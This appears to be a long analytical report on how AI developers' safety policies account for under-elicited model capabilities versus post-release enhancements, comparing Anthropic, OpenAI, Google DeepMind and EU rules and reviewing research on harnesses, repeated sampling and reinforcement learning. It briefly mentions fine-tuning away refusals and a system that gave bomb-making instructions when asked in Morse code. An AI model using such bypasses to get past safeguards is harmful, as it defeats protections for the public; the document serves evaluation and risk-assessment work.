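Anthropic has changed its approach more than once, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first version of the policy, from September 2023, set fixed numbers, including a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation, a sixfold buffer, and tests at least every three months. In October 2024, the company replaced the first two with more general requirements. Testers had to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, and the company had to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results.

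Anthropic gave practical reasons in a review of its first year under the policy. It reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict with its techniques how large a buffer should be. It also disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers. Step-by-step prompting was more than two years old by then, so leaving it out was an elicitation shortfall by almost any definition, although the company considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low.

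Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the general approach. It required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. The company used calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect of these methods. It then assessed whether the model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements".

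The six-month rule shows how loosely people use these terms. Anthropic calls what accumulates "elicitation methods" in the policy and "post-training enhancements" in the changelog entry that introduced the rule. This caused no problems, because the rule only sets a date for new tests. But someone who reads "elicitation" in the policy might include the six months in the allowance for shortfall, when they belong in the allowance for post-release enhancement.

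As written, version 2.2 fits the two allowances together fairly well. The testers do what realistic attackers could do, and the forecast covers improvements from that point until the next full assessment. The allowances no longer fit together if the testing falls short. Suppose the same model scores 1.5 times as high in the second round as in the first, and a factor of 1.2 came from step-by-step prompting that the testers should have used the first time. Real enhancement was then only a factor of 1.25. A company that used 1.5 for its next forecast and also added an allowance for under-elicitation would count part of the old shortfall twice.

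The policy also deliberately excluded from the test "surprising" advances and those that weren't "widely accessible", such as a rival laboratory's private harness. A deliberate exclusion is better than an accidental gap because critics can see it and argue about it, but it still has to suit the threat. Leaving out private methods makes sense if the worry is amateurs using a public product, but much less sense if it is a government that has stolen the weights.

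Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. At each danger threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For the less advanced biological and chemical threats, for example, the argument should show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

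Version 3.4 contains no numerical buffer and no rule on how to elicit a model's abilities. One advantage is that the company can't misplace a boundary between two allowances, because an argument about what people will do with a model has to cover both the abilities that testers missed and the harnesses that customers will build. The drawback is that readers have no number to check. They can't tell from the policy whether an overlap or a gap is likely, because that depends on how the company makes its argument each time.

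The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly available model, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A better harness for an existing model may not trigger an extra analysis, so the analysis might have to wait for the next report. The policy requires each report to include evaluation results for the models it covers, but doesn't specify whether testers must rerun the tests with newer methods. If they don't, a new report could use an old reference point.

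Anthropic may still have a margin. It has signed the EU Code, which requires one, and it handles legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents. But outsiders no longer have a public rule to compare with the company's practice.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a more definite reference point than any of the documents above. Its tests are meant to approximate what the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get from the AI model. Testers use the most capable settings, the best harnesses available at the time, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because harnesses and elicitation methods keep improving, and it commits to including this uncertainty in its assessments.

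Under that wording, one allowance ends and the other begins at the same point, the best methods available on the day of the test. A company that followed the wording closely would have little room for overlap between the two. It could still get the total badly wrong, because the framework contains no figure for the later improvement and no method for estimating one. Both allowances could also miss methods that others keep private, since "available" presumably means available to OpenAI.

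The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework builds the margin into its alert thresholds. The company sets each threshold far enough below a critical capability level to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, it can lower the threshold or test more often. The allowance therefore has to cover only the period until the next tests, whereas the EU Code sets no such end date.

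Testers equip the model with harnesses and other additions so that they also assess the systems people are likely to build with it, including some that won't exist until after the test. If the alert threshold also leaves room for those later systems, the company has allowed for them twice, once in the test score and again in the threshold. The company could easily avoid this by setting the threshold to allow only for the gains it expects beyond the harnesses it has already tried.

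### Can one sentence earn credit twice?

The December 2025 study that scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks scores elicitation and later enhancement separately. One criterion covers a company's justification that its elicitation matches that of potential attackers, and another covers its description of how it factors post-training enhancements into its assessments. The separation is useful because a policy can address one well without mentioning the other.

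It doesn't stop one sentence from counting towards both. Suppose a policy says "we fine-tune our models and give them advanced harnesses, so that our results reflect what users may achieve after release". (This invented sentence resembles METR's stated aim.) A grader could reasonably treat it as evidence of thorough elicitation and as evidence that the company has considered enhancement. But it would be a mistake to add up the scores and conclude that the company has two allowances, when it has one piece of testing that partly serves as each.

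The study's demand for a justification, which cost one company half its marks on elicitation, offers some protection. A similar demand would help with the boundary: a company should get full credit under both criteria only if it identifies which gains it has put in the score and which it has left for the margin. Graders could check this with the questions at the start of this section, and for the documents discussed here the answers would look roughly like this:

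| Policy | Where the shortfall allowance ends | Where the enhancement allowance begins | How long it lasts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | What attackers can do with state-of-the-art methods, or whatever "can likely be attained" | The time of assessment | Not stated | Overlap or gap, depending on the reading |
| METR's protocol (2024) | Moderate further effort, partly credited in the score | Not stated | A number of months that the developer chooses | Overlap, if the months include effort already credited |
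| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | What realistic attackers could do | The latest test results | Until the next full assessment | Overlap, if earlier tests fell short; a deliberate exclusion of surprising or restricted methods |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; new Risk Report every three to six months | Impossible to tell from the policy |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | The best methods available at the time of the test | The same point | Not stated | An allowance of the wrong size; a gap for private methods |
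| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Systems that people are likely to build with the model | Not stated | Until the next round of tests | Overlap, if the alert threshold covers the same systems |

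## Choosing where to draw the line

Assessors have to measure shortfall against a reference point, because nobody can measure everything a model can "really" do. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model, because more training, a new harness or a new way of interacting with it might still turn a failure into a success. So assessors need a rule for which gains count as shortfall. They could base it on when a technique became known, whether the weights changed, what the gain costs, or what a particular attacker could have done at release.

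To compare these rules, it helps to have some gains to sort. Imagine a model with open weights that its developer assesses and releases on 1 March. Over the following year, people raise its score on a cybersecurity test in six ways (the cases and prices are invented):

1. In June, someone publishes a new prompt, with a wording that nobody had tried. It costs nothing to use.
2. Someone runs the testers' own prompt with 100 times the inference compute, which raises the cost of the test from $500 to $50,000.
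3. In July, a company releases a free tool for analysing code, and users connect it to the model.
4. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model on 300 solved exercises by a standard method, for $200.
5. A well-funded laboratory puts the model through four months of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. The laboratory uses published methods, spends $5 million and puts the new weights online.
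6. In September, another company releases a stronger model, and a user has it write a harness for the old one in an afternoon, for $100.

### The date rule

*A gain is shortfall if, by the day of the assessment, someone had published instructions that would have produced it. Otherwise it is enhancement.*

Drawing the line at methods that were public at the time of testing is fair to testers, who are then held responsible only for methods they could have looked up. It is also fairly easy to apply afterwards, because papers and software releases are dated.

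The word "published" is important. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy instead counted the best techniques "we are aware of at the time". Taken literally, that wording sets a lower standard for testers who don't keep up with the research, because it excludes techniques they don't know about.

Deciding how broadly to describe a technique is harder. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Glazunov and Brand later raised performance by up to 20 times by letting the model use tools and reason step by step, among other changes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a reason to put serious work into elicitation before release. Tool use and step-by-step reasoning were both familiar ideas by 2024, so the gain was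 all shortfall if the technique is described in those broad terms. It was post-release enhancement if the technique is described as that particular set of tools connected in that particular way, which nobody had yet published.

Assessors can settle some of these arguments by asking whether following the published instructions would have produced the gain. "Train it on a few hundred solved exercises" would have produced the hobbyist's gain, but "try other wordings" would probably not have led anyone to the June prompt. However, automated prompt search is also a published method for finding untried wordings. If it would have found the June prompt, the gain from that prompt counts as elicitation shortfall.

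A worse problem with the date rule is that it sets no limit on resources. On 1 March, people already knew how to run a model for 100 times as long, or a million times as long, and how to spend $5 million or $500 million on reinforcement learning. If all of that counts as shortfall, the shortfall has no upper limit and nobody can quantify it.

### The weights rule

*A gain is shortfall if the weights are the same as on the day of the assessment. If someone has changed them, it is enhancement.*

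This rule is the easiest to check because it only requires comparing two files. It also matches the common intuition that if the weights haven't changed, it is still the same model and could have done earlier whatever it does now.

But changing the weights doesn't always add an ability. A little fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, so in 2023 Anthropic treated refusals as probably irrelevant to whether a model counted as dangerous. Under the weights rule, testers who left the refusals in and got a low score would have no shortfall to report. Li and Liu argue that the type of training doesn't show whether an ability was added either. Training on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more frequent. Finding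 out which has happened takes experiments, which the next section describes.

Unchanged weights also don't show that the model had the ability. The best evidence for this is the sixth case on the list, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), in which strong models wrote harnesses for weaker models whose weights stayed the same. The tasks came from four sets of questions about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The strong model received 195 sample questions with answers, tried out versions of its harness on them, and handed over a finished program, which the researchers then ran on the full test of 3,900 questions.

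In 57 of the study's 72 runs, the weaker model was GPT-5.4-mini. It averaged 48.8% across the four sets when asked directly and 76.3% with a harness. All 57 harnesses beat the direct approach, and the best one, which GPT-5.5 wrote, reached 91.2%. The builders needed little trial and error, typically testing their work on the sample questions about five times.

Under the weights rule, the whole 42-point rise is shortfall. But in many of the harnesses, ordinary program code answered questions by fixed rules instead of passing them to the model. On BigToM, a set of questions with two possible answers each, GPT-5.4-mini alone got 50.3% right, about the same as guessing. GPT-5.5's harnesses got 100%. Among the runs that recorded where each answer came from, fixed rules settled about 94% of the BigToM questions on average. In the best run overall, they settled 86% of all the questions. In one run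 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, they settled practically every question and scored 87.9%, so the researchers could have removed GPT-5.4-mini and got nearly the same result.

The model contributed more on MuMA-ToM, a set of questions about several people's beliefs and goals. Fixed rules settled only about 36% of the answers there, yet the best builder's harnesses raised the average score from 46.9% to 87.6%. Qian and colleagues found that harnesses helped most where the model had scored worst, and they take this as a sign that a harness mainly recovers ability the model has but doesn't use reliably. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a program that answered every question without the model would also show its largest gains where the model had scored worst.

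Whether the model or its harness performs the task matters for a danger threshold. If the harness can do the dangerous task by itself, an attacker doesn't need the model, and restricting the model won't stop the attack. One way to check would be to rerun the harness with random replies in place of the model's, and credit the model only with the difference in performance.

### The cost rule

*A gain is shortfall if a competent team could produce it for less than a stated amount of money and work. Otherwise it is enhancement.*

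A limit of, say, $10,000 and one month of an expert's time would bound the shortfall, which the date rule does not do. It also fits the intuition that missing a cheap trick is a worse failure than not paying for an expensive one.

Anthropic once had a rule of this kind. Its 2023 policy covered models that were dangerous either immediately or with extra techniques "corresponding to less than 1% of the total training cost". The policy counted only techniques the company knew of at the time, so it combined a cost rule with a date rule. It was more definite than most of what companies have published since.

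A percentage of training cost is an odd limit, though, because it rises with the model's cost even if attackers have no more money to spend. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which would make the limit $500,000. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the limit would be $10 million. It is also unclear whether running costs count towards the limit. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions took extra training of only about 0.05% of the original compute, far below the limit, but the two-hundredfold increase in inference compute is a running cost.

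Another way to judge effort is to look at why the model failed. METR sorts failures into three classes in its elicitation guidelines:

- Spurious failures have little to do with the model's underlying ability. A bug fix, a little training or a small change to the harness removes them, and the same fix works on nearly any kind of task. METR's examples include a harness that accidentally cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and a model that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left.
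- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggle to use something it read earlier.
- Tradeoffs are failures with an easy fix that may cause trouble on other tasks. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, for instance, but telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere.

The testers first try to remove all three kinds of failure on a set of practice tasks. In the final test, they correct any spurious failures, either by repairing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success. They leave real failures alone, provided they made an honest effort on the practice tasks. They can either correct tradeoffs in the final test as if they were spurious, or fix the main ones on the practice tasks and accept whatever remains.

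One option is to count only spurious failures, which METR calls "easily fixable", as elicitation shortfall. Outsiders could partly check how the failures were sorted. When a failure comes from the model's habits, METR expects that an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it. The same mistake should also recur, mostly in the same direction. A third party can read the records of the final test to see whether the testers followed the procedure.

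But how easy a fix is depends on what the tester knows. In hindsight, the wrong answers on the 2022 arithmetic test look spurious, because one short sentence removed most of them and helped on other reasoning tasks too. A tester who saw the same answers in March 2022 would have had good reason to call them real. Even METR's 2024 list of real failures includes difficulty with mental arithmetic or logic that the model can't avoid, although METR would not have made this particular mistake, because its guidelines require step-by-step reasoning from the start. The sentence was hard to find but easy to use, so a rule based on how easy a fix is has to specify whether that means finding the fix or using it.

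Whether a failure counts as real also changes as tools improve. METR counts a failure as real when finding or building the right harness would take a lot of labour. In the study by Qian and colleagues, strong models built such harnesses after a few trials. A failure that was real in 2024 may therefore be easy to fix now, even if the model hasn't changed.

Token budgets are especially awkward because failures involving them can fall into any of METR's three classes. A failure is spurious if someone mistakenly set the limit too low and the run stopped early, a tradeoff if the model ran out of tokens by being too careful, and real if the model misjudges, in either direction, how many tokens its approaches will need. A gain from 100 times the compute could come from removing any of these failures. Because testers can choose how to treat tradeoffs, two honest teams could follow the guidelines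 and report different scores for the same model.

METR warned that it had not confirmed by experiment that the three classes are natural groups, but they still seem useful for deciding which failures to correct before reporting a score. To mark the boundary between two allowances, they also need a date and a description of who would fix the failures.

### The actor rule

*A gain is shortfall if a named attacker could have achieved it at release, with the skill, money, time and access that attacker had. Otherwise it is enhancement.*

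Drawing the line at what a motivated bad actor would do comes closest to the purpose of a danger threshold, which is to predict what somebody might do with the model. Shah and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define elicitation this way. They say testers should look for the score likely to be reachable with an amount of fine-tuning, prompting or inference compute "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". They call that work "post-training enhancement", but here it counts as part of the elicitation shortfall.

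Shah and colleagues concede that there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation testers should do, because there will always be some way to improve the score. Testers could put in more quality-adjusted effort than the attacker would, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They leave the question open.

Improvements to a model have no natural stopping point, but an attacker has limited time and money, such as three months and $100,000. Assessors can therefore use these limits to draw the line, provided that they describe the attacker precisely enough.

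AI developers' safety policies currently don't usually specify the attacker a test should imitate. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker in the policies of twelve developers. Magic, which builds coding models, has one of the most detailed: a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" for biological and similar weapons. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for those weapons or for cyberattacks. Zhang objects that several of these policies also promise realistic testing, which nobody can check without knowing whom the test is supposed to imitate. Microsoft's policy, for example, calls for extrapolating elicitation resources to those available to the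 relevant attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives that passage 75% for its justification of elicitation, deducting points partly because the policy doesn't specify those resources.

Zhang asks whether testers should allow the model 5 attempts at a task or 100. If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, with 5 attempts, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, with 100. A "well-resourced" attacker might make either number of attempts, so a policy that uses only that phrase barely defines the shortfall.

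Testers don't have to spend as much time as an attacker would, because they start with advantages such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI simulated an attacker before it released open-weight models. Its researchers trained away the refusals and tried to make the model as capable as possible in dangerous fields by collecting specialist training data, teaching it to use a browser and a command line, and adding a harness that chose among several answers. In aggregate, the resulting models still scored below o3, which OpenAI already offered without releasing its weights. Few attackers know as much about training models as OpenAI does, so if the line between shortfall and enhancement is drawn at the capability reached in an exercise like this, it is probably higher than a realistic attacker would reach.

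The main objection to the actor rule is that once a model is public, millions of people try things with it, and an attacker can copy whatever they post. Suppose one prompt in a million brings out some dangerous ability, and people try prompts at random. A test team that tries 20,000 prompts has about a 2% chance of finding one that works, while users who try 10 million should find about ten. Users also try things that would not occur to most testers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release. That was a failure of the safeguards rather than a new ability, but people find new abilities by the same kind of search.

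The difference is smaller than it looks from the numbers, since testers don't search at random and most users aren't looking for anything dangerous. Still, no test team can match the public for variety, so we should expect a large enhancement allowance. The actor rule still holds, because on the day of release the attacker has only what people have already published, and what the public finds later counts as enhancement. The size of the allowance depends on how many people will use the model as well as on the pace of research. A model for a hundred vetted customers needs a smaller allowance than the same model in a free app.

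### The same gains under all four rules

The table sorts the six gains. Under the cost rule, the limit is $10,000 and one month of expert time, which covers using a method but not finding it. Under the actor rule, the attacker is a group of ten experienced programmers with three months and $100,000.

| Gain | Date rule | Weights rule | Cost rule | Actor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Enhancement | Shortfall | Shortfall | Enhancement |
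| 100 times the inference compute | Shortfall | Shortfall | Enhancement | Shortfall |
| New tool | Enhancement | Shortfall | Shortfall | Enhancement |
| Fine-tuning on 300 examples | Shortfall | Enhancement | Shortfall | Shortfall |
| Long reinforcement-learning run | Shortfall | Enhancement | Enhancement | Enhancement |
| Harness from a stronger model | Enhancement | Shortfall | Shortfall | Enhancement |

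The rules give conflicting answers for all six. Some of the entries are also debatable. The date column is based on the assumption that no published search method would have found the prompt, and the actor column on the assumption that the group would have found neither the prompt nor an equally good harness. The assumption about the harness may be wrong, because skilled people can still design better harnesses than models do. In the study by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini scored 93.9% with a human-designed harness, slightly higher than with the best harness any model wrote for it.

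Disagreement does no harm if a company picks one rule and uses it for both allowances. The trouble starts when the testing team sizes the shortfall by one rule and the forecasters size the enhancement by another:

| Rule for the shortfall | Rule for the enhancement | Counted twice | Counted by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Weights | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Prompt, tool, harness |
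| Weights | Date | Prompt, tool, harness | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| Cost | Date | Prompt, tool, harness | Inference compute, reinforcement learning |
| Actor | Date | None | Reinforcement learning |

In the top row, the testers' allowance includes every method published by March, while the forecasters' allowance includes only further training. Both teams therefore count the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning, which changed the weights using old methods. The prompt, the tool and the harness fall outside both allowances because they were new and left the weights unchanged. Only the extra inference compute is counted exactly once, by the testers.

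The total wouldn't necessarily show this. Suppose each gain multiplies the length of task the model can manage by 1.2. All six gains together multiply it by 1.2⁶, or about 3.0. The teams in the top row count five gains' worth and get 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The teams in the bottom row make only one mistake and get the same figure.

### A definition that fixes the reference point

Each rule leaves out something that another supplies. A date doesn't limit spending, and a spending limit means little without a date, because prices fall and techniques become easier to use. A named attacker comes with a budget, but testers still need to know which techniques to assume. The state of the weights is the only ingredient a definition can do without. An assessor could put the rest together like this (the details are again invented):

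> The reference date is 1 March. The shortfall allowance covers the difference between the measured score and the best score that a team of attackers could reach starting on that date. The team consists of ten experienced programmers with a basic knowledge of computer security and no state backing. They have rented computers, three months, $100,000 to spend at 1 March prices, and the same access to the model as the public. They may use only the techniques on the attached list. Points that the harness would score without the model do not count. The enhancement allowance covers any further rise, for whatever reason, in the score that such a team could reach by 1 March next year.

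The description of the attacker covers the six attributes that Zhang recommends: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Zhang also wants developers to write such descriptions before they test, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise, a company that gets an alarming result could decide afterwards to assume an attacker with less money.

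The list would name each technique and the publication or product it comes from. For this model it might include automated prompt search, worked examples, up to 100 attempts per task, any public tool, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by published methods, and harnesses written by people or by the best model on sale on 1 March.

Defining the enhancement allowance as "any further rise, for whatever reason" prevents gains from being counted twice or left out. The allowance starts at the score where the shortfall allowance stops and covers everything beyond it. The forecasters only need to decide whether a gain was already within the attacker's reach at the reference point, not whether it is really new.

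Here is where the six gains end up:

- The extra inference compute and the fine-tuning are shortfall, because the group could have afforded either one on 1 March with methods on the list.
- The new tool is enhancement. So is the new prompt, unless the automated search would have found it.
- The long reinforcement-learning run is enhancement, although its methods were on the list, because $5 million was far beyond the group's budget. The group benefits only when the laboratory puts the new weights online.
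- The harness is partly each. Whatever the best model on sale in March could have built is shortfall, and the extra that the September model achieves is enhancement.

The study by Qian and colleagues gives an idea of how a split like the last one might come out. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote harnesses for itself, they raised its average from 48.8% to 68.1%. GPT-5.5's harnesses averaged 87.5%. If GPT-5.4-mini had been the best builder available at the reference point, and GPT-5.5 had come later, the gain of about 39 points would have been roughly half shortfall and half enhancement. (These figures include points that the harness would score without the model, which the definition leaves out.)

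The definition also handles changes in access. If the developer had kept the weights on its own servers and offered no fine-tuning service until August, the group could not have fine-tuned the model in March. Any gain from using the new service would be enhancement, even though the method was years old. An assessor using the date rule would have called that gain a shortfall and blamed the testers for not trying something that no attacker could have done at the time.

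A company could still abuse the list by leaving off a well-known technique, so that its gain counts as enhancement instead of shortfall. The total would still be right if the forecasters noticed the omission, but the testers would look better than they should. It would be safer to have an outside evaluator write the list, or to require a reason for every well-known technique that is missing.

A company that worries about several kinds of attacker needs a separate reference point for each. It should not add the shortfall for a criminal group to the enhancement for a government, because the government's larger budget would create a gap between the two.

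OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. Such a commitment could come with a definition like the one above, so that a regulator would know what the margin is added to and what it has to cover.

The numbers in the definition are partly arbitrary, and another assessor might prefer five programmers or $500,000. Assessors can choose them for convenience as long as both allowances use the same numbers. A sensible choice is a level of effort that a second team could reproduce. A team can spend $100,000 and three months on a model and measure its score, but it can't run that experiment for an attacker with an unlimited budget.

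## Testing whether the ability was already in the model

A reference point sorts gains by what an attacker could have done on a given date, so nobody has to decide whether the model had an ability all along. The question still matters to developers, because if a model already has an ability and only needs the right prompt, somebody will probably find that prompt soon after release. Developers have more time to react to an ability that takes months of training to build. Researchers call the first kind of ability latent, but it is unclear whether anyone can measure this property.

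### Repeated sampling

The simplest way to look for a hidden ability is to give the model the same task many times. The chance of at least one success, worked out earlier for 5 and 100 attempts, has a general formula. For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task once in 200 tries on average has a 0.5% chance of success with one attempt, 39% with 100, and about 99% with 1,000. Two testers will therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can do the task if one allows a single attempt and the other allows 1,000.

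Testers don't know p, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k answers would include at least one of them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the standard formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 5 correct answers out of 1,000, the estimate for 100 attempts is 41%, close to the 39% above. The formula only works for k up to n, so it can't give an estimate for more attempts than the testers ran.

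It also gives zero whenever the testers saw no successes, and that zero is easy to misread. After 64 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence, and a model with that rate would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

A thousand attempts are only useful to someone who can recognise a successful one. An attacker breaking into a server can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked. Someone with a thousand laboratory protocols, about five of them correct, might need weeks to test each one. Taking the model's most common answer wouldn't help, because correct answers are rare. So even if p is the same in both cases, only the person attacking the server has the ability for practical purposes.

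A model can also get the right answer by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems their models solved. On GSM8K, the original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right. On AIME, it did so for five out of six, excluding one unclear case.

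### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or reveal them?

The largest debate about latent ability is whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer to decide the reward, creates new abilities or only makes existing successes more frequent. Testers can roughly predict what a later training run will achieve by sampling the original model many times, but only if the training doesn't create new abilities.

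Making existing successes more frequent can produce enormous gains. Training often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. Li and Liu write out the ideal result of such training, in which the odds of one response against another are

new odds = original odds × e^((difference in reward) ÷ β)

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000. The model that succeeded once in 200 tries would then succeed 99% of the time, without giving any answer that it couldn't give before. A model that succeeded once in a billion tries would still succeed only about once in 45,000. (The numbers are invented, and real training may fall well short of the ideal, because it can't reward a success that the model never happens to produce.)

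Yue and colleagues tested whether this is all that happens. They compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after such training, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and often overtook them.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. With 256 attempts, the original model solved 69.1% of the problems and the trained one 68.3%. Training for three times as long raised single-attempt accuracy to 28.3% but lowered the share solved with 256 attempts to 63.9%. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a trained version of the same model solved 19, all among the 23 that the original solved.

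The original model's lead is often small, and on one easier test the trained model stayed slightly ahead, by 97.2% to 96.2%, so it is safer to say that the original model catches up than that it overtakes. The result still counts against treating a training run as the upper limit of elicitation, because an attacker who could check answers automatically would have solved far more problems with 256 attempts on the original model than with one attempt on the trained model.

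By contrast, a model that Yue and colleagues tested after fine-tuning on a stronger model's written solutions did much better than the original model at every number of attempts. This suggests that it learned something new from the solutions.

*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can also give a model new abilities. After long training on a varied set of tasks, the model beat its original across a wide range of attempt counts, including on tasks where the original failed every time. The researchers could sample the original only a limited number of times, so its success rate on those tasks may have been tiny rather than zero. But for an attacker with a similar sampling budget, the trained model could do something that the original could not.

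*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that training creates new abilities, by improving the separate steps of a task until the model can complete sequences it could not complete before. A hypothetical example shows why the two sides can disagree about the same result. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the task about once in 1,000 tries. Raising its success rate on each step to 90% raises that to about one in three. One side can say that training revealed the ability, since the model could already do every step. The side that favors new abilities can reply that the model almost never completed the whole task before.

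Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at which parts of an answer account for the gain from training. Training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the original model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain with no other intervention.

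The opening word contains no mathematics, so the third of the gain that came from it is good evidence of ability the original model already had. The 4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because answers averaged about 6,200 tokens and the trained model therefore supplied roughly 250 in each one, often at points where the solution could have gone another way. Accuracy was 18.4% with the trained model's choices and 14.7% when Zhang and colleagues used the original model's preferred token at the points of disagreement. The trained model was therefore contributing choices the original would not have made by itself.

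### Training with random rewards

One way to test whether training reveals an ability or teaches it is to train a model without telling it which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers improved it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers improved it by 24.1.

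Since a coin toss contains no information about mathematics, the model must already have had most of what it needed. Shao and colleagues found that the model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code, and this helps to explain the gain. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it, and the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

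That habit probably explains only part of the 21.4-point gain, though. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same, a rise in code use from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a rise to 100% less than 12. (This calculation is not in the study.)

The effect also depends heavily on the model. Most models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) later found that such rewards helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of task. A lack of improvement from random rewards therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

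Researchers have proposed several explanations for the Qwen result:

- **The training method favours common responses.** In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a limit on how far each training step can change the model. The limit is meant to keep training stable, but it also tends to amplify responses that were already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives this limit a smaller role, finding that under random rewards it mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.
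- **The model had seen the questions.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to test questions in the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how random rewards could switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Some of Shao and colleagues' own results fit this. On AIME problems from 2025, which people wrote after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.
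- **The starting score was too low.** Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several studies of reinforcement learning, including this one, compare the trained model with a poorly prompted original. They think training should at least beat the score from a few worked examples in the prompt, which costs nothing. In the terms used here, the "gain" from training may include an elicitation shortfall in the first measurement.

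If memorised answers explain a gain, the model already contained the answers to the test, but these would not help an attacker with a new problem.

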